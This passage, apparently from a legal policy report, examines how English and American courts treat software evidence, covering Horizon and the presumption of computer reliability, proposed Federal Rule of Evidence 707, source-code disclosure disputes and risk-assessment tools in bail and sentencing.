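Many critics see the presumption as a main cause of the scandal. Lawal and colleagues write that it was what allowed the wrongful convictions, and that most of the prosecutions would probably have failed if the Post Office had had to prove that Horizon was reliable.

The presumption hardly appears in the records. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* states that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. Mason accepts the lawyer Graham Smith's point that, apart from road traffic cases, there is little or no case law in which a party explicitly relied on it. But Mason argues that the prosecution barrister in Misra's trial did use it, and points out that a shortage of reported cases doesn't prove that nobody invoked it.

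A presumption can also affect a case without anyone mentioning it. If courts presume that the computer was right, the prosecutor has no reason to raise the subject, and a defence lawyer who knows the rule may advise a guilty plea. Records that don't mention the presumption are therefore weak evidence of whether it affected a case.

The cases from before 2000 are more informative. Section 69 was still in force when the Post Office prosecuted the Northumberland postmistress in 1998. Most of the Capture prosecutions must also have come under this stricter rule, because Horizon replaced Capture at around the time of the repeal. The rule did not protect those defendants. A guilty plea would have bypassed it, and at trial the Post Office might have needed only a witness to say that the computer had been working.

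Fujitsu was willing to supply such witnesses. In *Bates*, Mr Justice Fraser found that the company had a standard form of words for court statements about its records, which it had used in 2010 and used again in the trial before him. The wording was that the system had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information. This closely followed section 69, which Parliament had repealed a decade or more earlier. If section 69 had still been in force, the Post Office could have offered the court the same assurance.

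If instead the presumption had applied but disclosure had been full, Misra's lawyers would have had the notes about the fault at 60 branches and Fujitsu's records of other errors. According to the Law Commission, very little evidence should be enough to rebut the presumption, and these documents were much more than that. The Post Office would then have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Horizon was reliable, which it could not do even on the lower standard of proof in *Bates*.

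So non-disclosure looks like the larger cause, and it is the reason the Court of Appeal gave for quashing the convictions. But the presumption made non-disclosure more damaging. When the prosecution has to prove that a system works, missing records leave a gap in its own case, and a judge may ask about them. The presumption instead requires the defendant to raise doubt about the system, which is harder without those records, so an organisation that keeps quiet about its faults is better off than one that investigates them.

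### Proposals for a new rule

The government was slow to reconsider the presumption. In 2020 Alex Chalk, then a justice minister, asked the barrister Paul Marshall for recommendations, which Marshall wrote with Mason, Christie and six others. In May 2022 another minister, James Cartlidge, replied that there were "no plans to review the presumption", because it applied widely and a defendant could rebut it. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence and views on whether the presumption was fit for purpose and what should replace it.

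Restoring section 69 unchanged would be difficult in practice because nearly every prosecution now involves a computer, and the section could apply to every text message and email. The government suggested exempting material that a device merely captures. Mason doubts that this distinction can be maintained, because police extract messages from phones with software that also has faults.

He would sort evidence by whether anyone disputes it. First, the two sides would identify the electronic evidence they agree on, such as emails they had sent each other, and the court would accept it without further proof. The court would then order technical disclosure and expert evaluation for whatever remained in dispute. A subpostmaster could then challenge Horizon's figures without forcing anyone to prove that a phone had been working. But the scheme relies on a defence lawyer noticing that there is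 something to dispute, and a lawyer who took Horizon's figures for granted would have accepted them at the first stage.

Lawal and colleagues, who study the use of AI in criminal justice, propose sorting evidence into three tiers by the kind of technology that produced it. A system's tier would depend on how complex it is, how much human interpretation it needs and how well an outside body regulates it.

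| Tier | Examples | What the prosecution would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex probabilistic systems | Facial recognition, risk assessment models, generative AI | Sources of training data, error rates for different groups of people, peer-reviewed validation; independent accreditation and expert testimony would add to this |
| Semi-automated technologies | DNA mixture analysis, AI that flags drivers using phones | That the operator followed the manufacturer's procedures; the court would then presume reliability unless the defence rebutted it |
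| Regulated, rule-based devices | Breathalysers, body cameras | That the device worked according to the manufacturer's guidelines, for example with a calibration certificate; the defence could demand maintenance records |

They cite Peter Marrable as an example of a defendant who rebutted a presumption in the middle tier. A speed camera recorded him at 72 mph in a temporary 50 mph zone, and he successfully challenged the reading with GPS data. He was lucky to have an independent record of the event, whereas a subpostmaster whose only accounts were on Horizon had none.

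Horizon does not fit neatly into these tiers. It used no machine learning and followed fixed rules, so by complexity of method it belongs near the bottom. But it was an enormous system, no regulator tested it as the Home Office tests breathalysers, and its errors were very hard to see from outside. Lawal and colleagues are clear that any reform should cover Horizon's branch accounts. A scheme that reserves its heaviest scrutiny for AI could still give too little to ordinary accounting software like Horizon, whose data helped to convict the subpostmasters.

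They expect the burden on routine cases to be small, because a short statement from whoever maintains the system would often be enough, with a fuller inquiry only if the defence raised a specific challenge. But Fujitsu's witnesses provided something close to such a statement, so its value would depend on the other part of the proposal, a duty to disclose known bugs, error reports, maintenance history and any remote access. Having to attach a list of known faults would make it harder for a witness to state that there were none that mattered.

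### Parliament and the rule-makers

In February 2026 a group of peers tried to bring back section 69 by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*. The law reform charity JUSTICE also briefed Parliament on the bill.

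The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, conceded that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she objected that such a broad amendment might bring the criminal courts to a standstill (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Prosecutors rely every day on text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency, and they might have to prove that each computer involved had been working. She considered the case different where computer evidence was the sole or main basis of a conviction. That test would have covered many of the Horizon trials, though it might miss a case in which the software's figure led investigators to the rest of the evidence, such as a subpostmaster's admission that she had signed false accounts.

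Baroness Kidron responded to the minister by asking how the law could let computer evidence escape scrutiny if such evidence is so common that the law can't change. Parallel Parliament also reproduces her speech. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment and came back in March with a narrower one.

The new version, which Parallel Parliament prints in full, would have abolished the presumption. A court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give the parties a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence. This largely answers the worry about routine cases, because an undisputed text message would need no proof. The second condition is the weak point, because a judge who thought Horizon obviously sound could have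 decided that a subpostmaster with no documents had no reasonable challenge to make. She would then have been in roughly the same position as Misra. Much would therefore have depended on what the rules said about disclosure.

Supporters also had a new argument, based on the law in other countries. Levitt had described that law in a letter to Lord Arbuthnot, which he summarised for the House. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts require systems to have met formal test protocols, and Indian law sets out a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that criminal justice in those countries has not ground to a halt. This is a good answer to the prediction of a standstill, and England's own courts managed with section 69 until 2000, although with far fewer digital records. But it doesn't show that the stricter rules catch faulty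 software. India's process, for instance, depends on signed certificates, and the person who signs one may not know about a fault or may lie about it.

The amendment had support from both main opposition parties in the Lords. Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear" and complained that the government's call for evidence was almost a year old, according to Parallel Parliament. But after meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot believed she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. These rules govern how criminal cases run, and a committee of judges, lawyers and others can change them without a new Act. Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, saying she trusted the minister to carry on with the work. The Bill became the Victims and Courts Act in May 2026, according to UK Parliament.

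Court rules are quicker to change than statutes, but they can do less. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on evidence from computers, with rules "to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Such rules would leave the presumption in place. At its next meeting, the committee signed a new set of amendments, the No. 2 Rules. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence, but on a similar question they record the committee's view that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law.

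The presumption about computers is also common law. By the same reasoning, the committee could require a prosecutor to give notice that a case depends on software, or to list the system's known faults, but abolishing the presumption would take an Act of Parliament or a decision of the higher courts. Requiring the list of faults might well help someone in Misra's position more than abolishing the presumption without requiring the list. Kidron asked the minister in March how the victim of a glitch can make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

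## How do American courts decide whether software evidence may be heard?

In American federal courts, a prosecutor who calls an expert has to persuade the judge that the expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the result. Seema Misra's lawyers had no such rule to rely on. But the rule applies only to experts, and software can produce the same kind of conclusion without one. If a police officer prints out a program's answer and reads it to the jury, it isn't clear that anyone has to show that the program works.

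The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence has worked on this gap since 2023 but has not closed it. Defendants have gone to court to find out how the programs work, and their success has depended heavily on the court.

### The reliability test for experts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four conditions for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, her testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, her principles and methods must be reliable, and she must have applied them reliably to the facts of the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a judge might ask whether anyone has tested a method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether the field generally accepts it. Some state courts follow *Frye v. United States* (1923) and ask only about general acceptance.

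The side that calls the expert must show that she more likely than not satisfies each condition. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the drafting committee, explains that many courts used to neglect this standard. He says they treated the conditions as questions of weight for the jury until a 2023 amendment put the standard into the text of the rule.

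*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how the test works when an expert relies on software. Michigan police found a pistol in the house where Daniel Gissantaner was living, and his criminal record made it illegal for him to possess one. The DNA on the gun came from three people, and the laboratory linked Gissantaner to a contributor who had left only about 7% of it. A DNA mixture program called STRmix produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million. Gissantaner asked the trial judge to exclude this result. She appointed two experts, heard their evidence and excluded it, largely because she doubted that the laboratory had validated the program well enough for such a small contribution.

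The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision. Researchers had validated STRmix, journals had published the results, and many laboratories used it. The court held that this satisfied Rule 702 and that the defence could put its remaining doubts to the jury.

The two courts disagreed mainly about how closely a program's tests must resemble the case at hand. The appeals court's approach makes it easier to admit results from a program with a good general record. A defendant who argues that the program is weak on samples like his must then persuade jurors, who may find the point much harder to follow than a judge would.

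### When no expert testifies

Evidence also has to be authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it claims it is. This test is much easier to pass, because Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic. For a machine's output, the party can meet the test under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a written certificate can replace a live witness.

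The difference between the two standards can decide a case. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a program's method is reliable. Under Rule 702 she must exclude an expert's conclusion that rests on it, because 30% falls short of "more likely than not". Under Rule 901 she must ask whether a reasonable jury could find the method reliable, so she might still admit the evidence.

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses a program to reach her opinion. Furman explains that it does not clearly apply when the output is admitted through a certificate, or through an ordinary witness who "pressed the button" without knowing how the system works. He gives a facial recognition result as an example of the second route. A certificate establishes only that the output is authentic, so the opponent can still object that it is unreliable, but judges have no settled standard for deciding that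 objection.

Police often use software from Cellebrite to copy the contents of a phone. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said that a plain copy may need no expert. If someone then feeds the messages into an AI tool that identifies patterns or infers relationships, the result is an opinion that would normally come from an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has worked on the proposed rule from the start, told the meeting that a judge could currently admit such an analysis through an ordinary witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702. An officer might tell a jury that the software had identified the defendant as the key contact in a drug ring, without being able to explain how it had reached that result.

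### Why a program is not a witness

Courts usually protect against unreliable claims by letting the opposing side cross-examine the person who made them. A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away she was standing and whether she had her glasses on, but can't ask a program why it treated a faint trace of DNA as real. Although the lawyer can question the officer who ran the program, the officer may know only how to operate it.

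The rule against hearsay addresses a similar problem with people's statements. A witness generally can't repeat what someone else said outside court to prove that it was true, because the speaker isn't there to answer questions. But the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so the rule usually doesn't cover a computer's output. Furman adds that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and that an AI process can't be cross-examined.

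Defendants have also challenged software evidence under their constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), a New York defendant argued that the source code (the instructions written by programmers) of the DNA program TrueAllele was in effect his accuser. The state's highest court rejected his argument because he had been able to cross-examine Mark Perlin, who developed the program. That reasoning gives little help to a defendant who can cross-examine only the officer presenting a program's printout.

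The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that American evidence law can mostly cope with AI, except when non-expert witnesses repeat its output (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty, though the hearsay rule would normally stop the officer from testifying that a stranger in a bar had reached the same conclusion. Bellin would have rule-makers extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI.

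This approach is attractively simple, because judges apply the hearsay rule every day and the party offering the statement would have to find an exception for it. It would not keep out all AI output, and Bellin doesn't want it to. Much would depend on the exceptions. The federal business records exception, for instance, admits a routine record unless the opponent shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. If the output of a company's AI system qualified for that exception, a defendant would have to find evidence against a system she couldn't inspect, much as subpostmasters did with Horizon.

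### The attempt to write Rule 707

Furman's committee instead borrowed the test for experts. It drafted a new Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which covers every kind of expert and which the committee had only just changed. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer.

The draft published in August 2025 would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four conditions if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a witness. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments." Under this draft, the officer with the phone analysis would have had to make the same showing as an expert.

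The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. But many people complained that "machine-generated" could cover emails and faxes, and that nobody could tell which instruments counted as simple. Others wanted separate standards for machines. Testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing objected to making every reader translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms.

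The Washington Legal Foundation raised a more surprising objection in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026). It praised the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argued that the rule's text would let more of it in. The effect would depend on what judges do now. If they usually refuse to hear a program's conclusions without an expert, a rule describing how to offer them without one might encourage people to try. If judges already admit most of these conclusions, the rule would make admission harder.

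In May 2026 the committee considered three new versions. One would always have required an expert to satisfy the judge that the output was reliable. Another would also have required the expert to appear at trial, so the other side could cross-examine her. Members preferred the third, a compromise that would normally require an expert but let the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

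| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | Products of "artificial intelligence", with a definition from a 2020 Act of Congress |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not required | Ordinarily required; in exceptional circumstances other proof will do |
| Notice to the other side | Not in the text | Reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond |
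| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them |

The exemption in the redraft would cover evidence such as a distance from Google Maps, which courts already accept. The committee kept the four conditions the same but copied them into the new rule so that readers would not have to look them up in Rule 702.

The committee's draft note to judges, which is more detailed than the rule, advises them to consider whether the training data represents the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. According to the note, judges should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The party offering the result can overcome this by calling an expert to explain how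 the developers trained the system and to show, for example through good validation studies, that its error rate is low.

Even under the redraft, jurors might never see an expert. Roth pointed out that the party offering the output might present an expert only to the judge, perhaps in a written statement, and then use the output at trial without the expert. The draft note concedes that the inability to cross-examine would be a concern, and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, asked the committee to discuss whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

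The new definition covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. A facial recognition program probably fits, and a DNA program might. An accounting system like Horizon, which adds up a branch's deposits, probably doesn't, because it only reports a total. The change spares courts from arguments over emails, but it would also leave evidence from such a system subject to the weaker rules on authenticity.

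### Is there a problem to solve?

The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represented it at the May meeting, said the problem of litigants offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet arisen in court. In her view, judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. She also worried about how the rule would affect familiar technologies that combine AI with other methods, and doubted that exempting undisputed facts would reliably protect them. The department has an interest in the outcome because its prosecutors offer a great deal of software evidence, but any judge applying the rule would still have to deal with her concern about mixed technologies.

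Owens told the committee that federal defenders are already seeing this evidence in their cases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said in their comments that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases.

Judges rarely write about evidence that nobody disputes, so court rulings are as poor a guide to the size of the problem as they were to the English presumption. A count of rulings would probably support the Justice Department's position for that reason. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. It may, but only if defence lawyers notice the evidence and have the means to challenge it.

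*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, responds to a proposal by the law professor Edward Imwinkelried to repeal the rule, which allows a party to authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process is accurate. Imwinkelried argues that accuracy is a question of reliability and does not belong in the rules on authenticity. Daniel Capra, the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, agreed that the rule was an odd fit but feared that repeal would cause trouble for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

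The essay finds only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule, twelve in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. Most concerned phones, computers and other fairly complicated electronics, rather than scales. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in just two. In the other 17, someone else raised it, and the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in ten of those. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mentioned the simpler method of calling a witness who knows what the item is.

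Some of these judges did ask whether the machine was accurate. A federal court in New York refused to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance, because the government's certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A court in Mississippi rejected certificates for data on a UPS truck's movements for a similar reason. So a certificate isn't always enough to get software evidence admitted, and the rule that Imwinkelried wants to repeal can provide some of the scrutiny that Rule 707 is meant to add. Repealing it without a replacement could leave software that falls outside the definition of AI with even less scrutiny.

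The sample is too small to support much more than that. The courts found the evidence inadmissible in seven of the 19 cases, or 37%. Even if the 19 were a random sample of all such disputes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The sample isn't random, because judges often rule on evidence orally and many rulings never reach the commercial databases used for the essay. The study can show that judges sometimes mix up authenticity and reliability, for example, but not how often software evidence reaches a jury unexamined.

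In May 2026 the committee unanimously postponed a decision to hear from technologists and practising lawyers in the autumn. It met in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the day began with a panel on deepfakes, fabricated recordings or images that raise a separate question of authenticity. A lawyer from OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images.

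The redraft of Rule 707 needs another round of public comment, so the rule could not have become law at that meeting. Its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the work on AI rules as stuck in disputes over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it. Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive its public comment period. Even if the committee revives it, the earliest possible date for the rule is December 2029, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay.

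### Getting access to the program

A reliability test is of limited use to a defendant who can't find out how the program works. Defence lawyers have therefore asked courts to order disclosure, usually of the source code. The code tends to belong to a private company, so prosecutors can often truthfully say they don't have it.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), an early case on this question in New Jersey's Supreme Court, defendants charged with drink-driving wanted to examine the code of the Alcotest, the breath-testing device that the police had used. The court sent the case back so that software specialists for both sides could review the code. They found a fault that could produce a wrong reading when the first two breath samples differed too much and the device took a third. The court still held that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use, provided that the manufacturer fixed the fault and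 prosecutors recalculated the results of tests with a third sample.

Neither side won outright in *Chun*. The review exposed a real fault in an instrument that looks about as routine as forensic technology gets, but it did not discredit the device as the defendants had hoped.

A California appeals court took a different view in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015). Prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder after TrueAllele linked him to DNA from the scene. He asked for the program's source code, and the trial judge ordered its disclosure. Perlin, whose company Cybergenetics sells the program, refused because he said the code was a trade secret, so the judge excluded the TrueAllele evidence. The appeals court overturned that decision. California law gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to withhold it, and Chubbs had not made a specific enough case that he needed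 the code. The court accepted that scientists could test the program's reliability without reading the code.

Chubbs could hardly give specific reasons to suspect code he had never read, which is the same circular problem that Mason complains of in English courts.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), another defendant facing TrueAllele evidence had more success. Corey Pickett was awaiting trial for murder in New Jersey, and his lawyers wanted an independent expert to review the code before the judge decided whether the scientific community accepted the program. Cybergenetics offered to let the expert look at the code under supervision and take notes by hand, but only if the expert accepted liability of $1 million for any leak. The trial judge refused to order less restrictive terms.

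The appeals court reversed the decision and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. It told judges to consider whether the defence has a rational basis for its request, including support from an expert, how specific the request is, and how the court can protect the company's property. Pickett's lawyers had supplied expert evidence that independent review mattered, and could point to faults found in other DNA programs. The court also noted that Perlin had co-written many of the studies that supported his own program.

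*Chubbs* and *Pickett* concerned the same company's software, so the difference in outcome had little to do with the technology. The California court asked why this defendant needed the code when validation studies existed, while the New Jersey court asked how it could judge those studies without an independent look at the code.

Facial recognition poses another difficulty because prosecutors often do not offer the result as evidence. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey detectives investigating an armed robbery sent a security camera image to the New York police, whose facial recognition search produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs. At trial, the jury would have heard about the witnesses' choices, and neither Rule 702 nor the proposed Rule 707 would have applied to the software that led the police to him.

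Arteaga asked for information about the search, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers joined a brief supporting him. The trial judge denied the request, but the appeals court ordered disclosure of material including the program's identity, design and error rates, the database the police had searched, and any changes they had made to the image. The court reasoned that Arteaga needed this information to challenge the witnesses' identification and the quality of the investigation, and perhaps to argue that the police should have looked at someone else. For instance, if the program had ranked several other men above him, his lawyer could have asked why the detectives had not shown those men's photographs to the witnesses.

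### Trade secrets and protective orders

Companies like Cybergenetics have a serious argument for secrecy, since they spend years developing a program that a rival could copy if it obtained the code. They also argue that reading the code is a poor way to find out whether a program works. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. A laboratory can validate the program in far less time.

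Testing is the better way to measure how often a program errs on ordinary samples, but it can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one mixture in 2,000, a laboratory that tests 500 mixtures has about a 78% chance of never encountering it. A reviewer might spot it by reading the part of the program that handles unusual samples, without reading all 170,000 lines. The third-sample fault in *Chun* was similar, because it appeared only when the device had to do something that most tests did not require.

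Another example is the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner developed. In *United States v. Johnson* (2016), the federal judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on Furman's committee, ordered the city to give the defence the program's source code. The defence's expert found that the program left some DNA data out of its calculations, which its users would not have known. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence before any court ruled on how much the omission mattered.

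*Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, is the best-known reply to the trade secret argument. Wexler argues that criminal courts need no special privilege for trade secrets because protective orders are enough. Judges routinely use such orders when companies sue each other over stolen designs, and lawyers and experts working for a direct competitor then get to see the secrets. A defence expert in a murder case is much less likely to steal them.

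This seems right as far as the company's property is concerned. A court that can protect a secret when a business rival examines it can also protect it when a public defender does, and *Pickett* adopted essentially this solution. Some courts have still allowed the secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company would not reveal how it calculated the score.

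Protective orders work less well for other defendants. An expert who finds a fault under such an order may be unable to tell the next defence lawyer, who must then pay someone to find it again. The code in *Johnson* stayed confidential for more than a year, until Caproni lifted the order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. A court could avoid much of this by keeping the code confidential but letting the expert describe any faults to lawyers whose clients face results from the same program.

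## Do judges follow risk scores when they decide on bail and sentence?

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a secret risk score at sentencing but tried to stop judges from relying on such scores too heavily. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge cited that rating when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years.

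Loomis argued that he had a due process right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He also objected that the score was based on data about groups rather than about him, and that it took account of his sex. The court ruled against him. Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and the sentencing judge had given other reasons for the sentence. The judge had since said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

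Under the ruling, a judge may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely serve a sentence in the community. The limit on prison decisions is hard to apply in practice, because the court let judges use scores to pick out low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. A judge who gives those alternatives to low scorers and imprisons everyone else has used the score to decide who goes to prison.

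The court also required every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score to include written warnings that the company keeps its formula secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some researchers have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The warnings must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

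A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case objected that such warnings don't equip a judge to evaluate a score. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" still doesn't know whether the tool overstates a Black defendant's risk slightly or by half, so she can't tell how far to discount the score. She may also stop reading a paragraph that appears in every report. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

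According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that its secret formula is close to a weighted sum of a defendant's characteristics, much like the published instruments. Publishing the weights would have let Loomis check how his score was calculated, but the judge would still have needed error rates from Wisconsin to know how reliable it was.

*Loomis* assumes that a judge can consider a score without deferring to it. Researchers have tested that assumption mainly at bail hearings, where judges make many similar decisions and the outcomes for people they release are known within months.

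### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial to test how a risk assessment instrument affects real judges' decisions, which also took place in Wisconsin. A clerk in Dane County numbered cases as they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, court staff gave the judge a printout with the Public Safety Assessment's scores, its recommendation and the record behind them. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

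In this trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of hearings without the printout and 75.5% with it. The case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published also show which recommendations the judge accepted.

| The tool's recommendation | Judge did the same without seeing it | Judge did the same after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a deposit | 85% of 599 cases | 89% of 613 cases |
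| Cash bail | 43% of 344 cases | 52% of 335 cases |

The judge saw the tool's recommendations but still rejected nearly half of those for cash bail. Most of the overrides were lenient. The tool recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, and the judge imposed it in about a quarter. These results give little support to the idea that cautious judges give in to a harsh tool. The recommendations did have some influence, both toward cash bail and away from it.

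The full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, found a larger effect for some defendants. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that when defendants had a high risk score for new criminal activity (5 out of 6), judges ordered release without a deposit in 45% of cases with the printout and 58% without it. Nearly all of the difference was due to judges setting bail of $500 or less instead. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the printout, so some of the effect may have come from their arguments.

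To test whether the tool improved the judge's decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the two groups of hearings. They can't count her mistakes directly, because they never see what jailed defendants would have done if released. But since defendants were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released without a deposit. Suppose that share is 70%. If 52% of one group are released without a deposit and commit no new crime, another 18% got cash bail they didn't need. If the figure in the second group is 53%, then 17% got unnecessary cash bail. The difference is one percentage point, and it would be the same if the true share were 65% or 80%.

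The real figures were close to these. In the preliminary data from Imai and colleagues, 52.4% of defendants in hearings without the printout were released and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in hearings with it. Another 22.4% without the printout and 21.3% with it were released and did commit a new crime. Differences this small could easily be chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in error rates overall or for men, women, white or non-white defendants. They also estimated that following the tool alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed.

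Griffin and colleagues found no effect on missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool sorted people poorly in Dane County, where those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail rarely changes anyone's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave if released without a deposit but behave if they had to pay some bail.

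If the second explanation is right, a judge could have followed every recommendation and the crime figures would hardly have changed. Unchanged outcomes are therefore weak evidence that she resisted the tool. The agreement rates are better evidence, but they may come from very few people. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the judge" and Griffin and colleagues to "Commissioners", the officials who run these hearings, and neither publication gives the number of decision-makers. One sceptical commissioner who handled a large share of the hearings could account for much of the result.

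### Overrides in a city with 62 judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a much larger group of judges, who handled 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Their working conditions seem very likely to produce automation bias. Judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, from a written report that showed two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor hardly ever came, and the public defender said little.

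The outcome nevertheless departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. When the tool recommended detention, 54% of defendants were released, and when it recommended release, 12% stayed in jail. Agreement in the other 82% of cases does not by itself show that judges deferred to the tool. It recommended release for 84% of defendants, so a judge who ignored the report and released everyone would have agreed with it slightly more often than these judges did.

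Not all of these departures were deliberate. The researchers counted a defendant as detained if he stayed in jail because he could not pay bail. A judge who set bail that she wrongly thought a defendant could afford might therefore appear to have overridden a recommendation to release him.

To measure the tool's influence, the researchers compared defendants just above and just below a cut-off. The program adds up points on a detailed scale and converts the total to a score from 1 to 6. A 6 for new criminal activity triggers a recommendation to detain. Defendants just below the cut-off for a 6 have almost the same records as those just above it, so a sudden drop in release there must be due mostly to the label. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points, which suggests that a difference of a point or so determined whether roughly one in seven defendants near the cut-off were released.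 Because the score and the recommendation change together, the comparison can't separate their effects. It also doesn't apply to defendants far from the cut-off.

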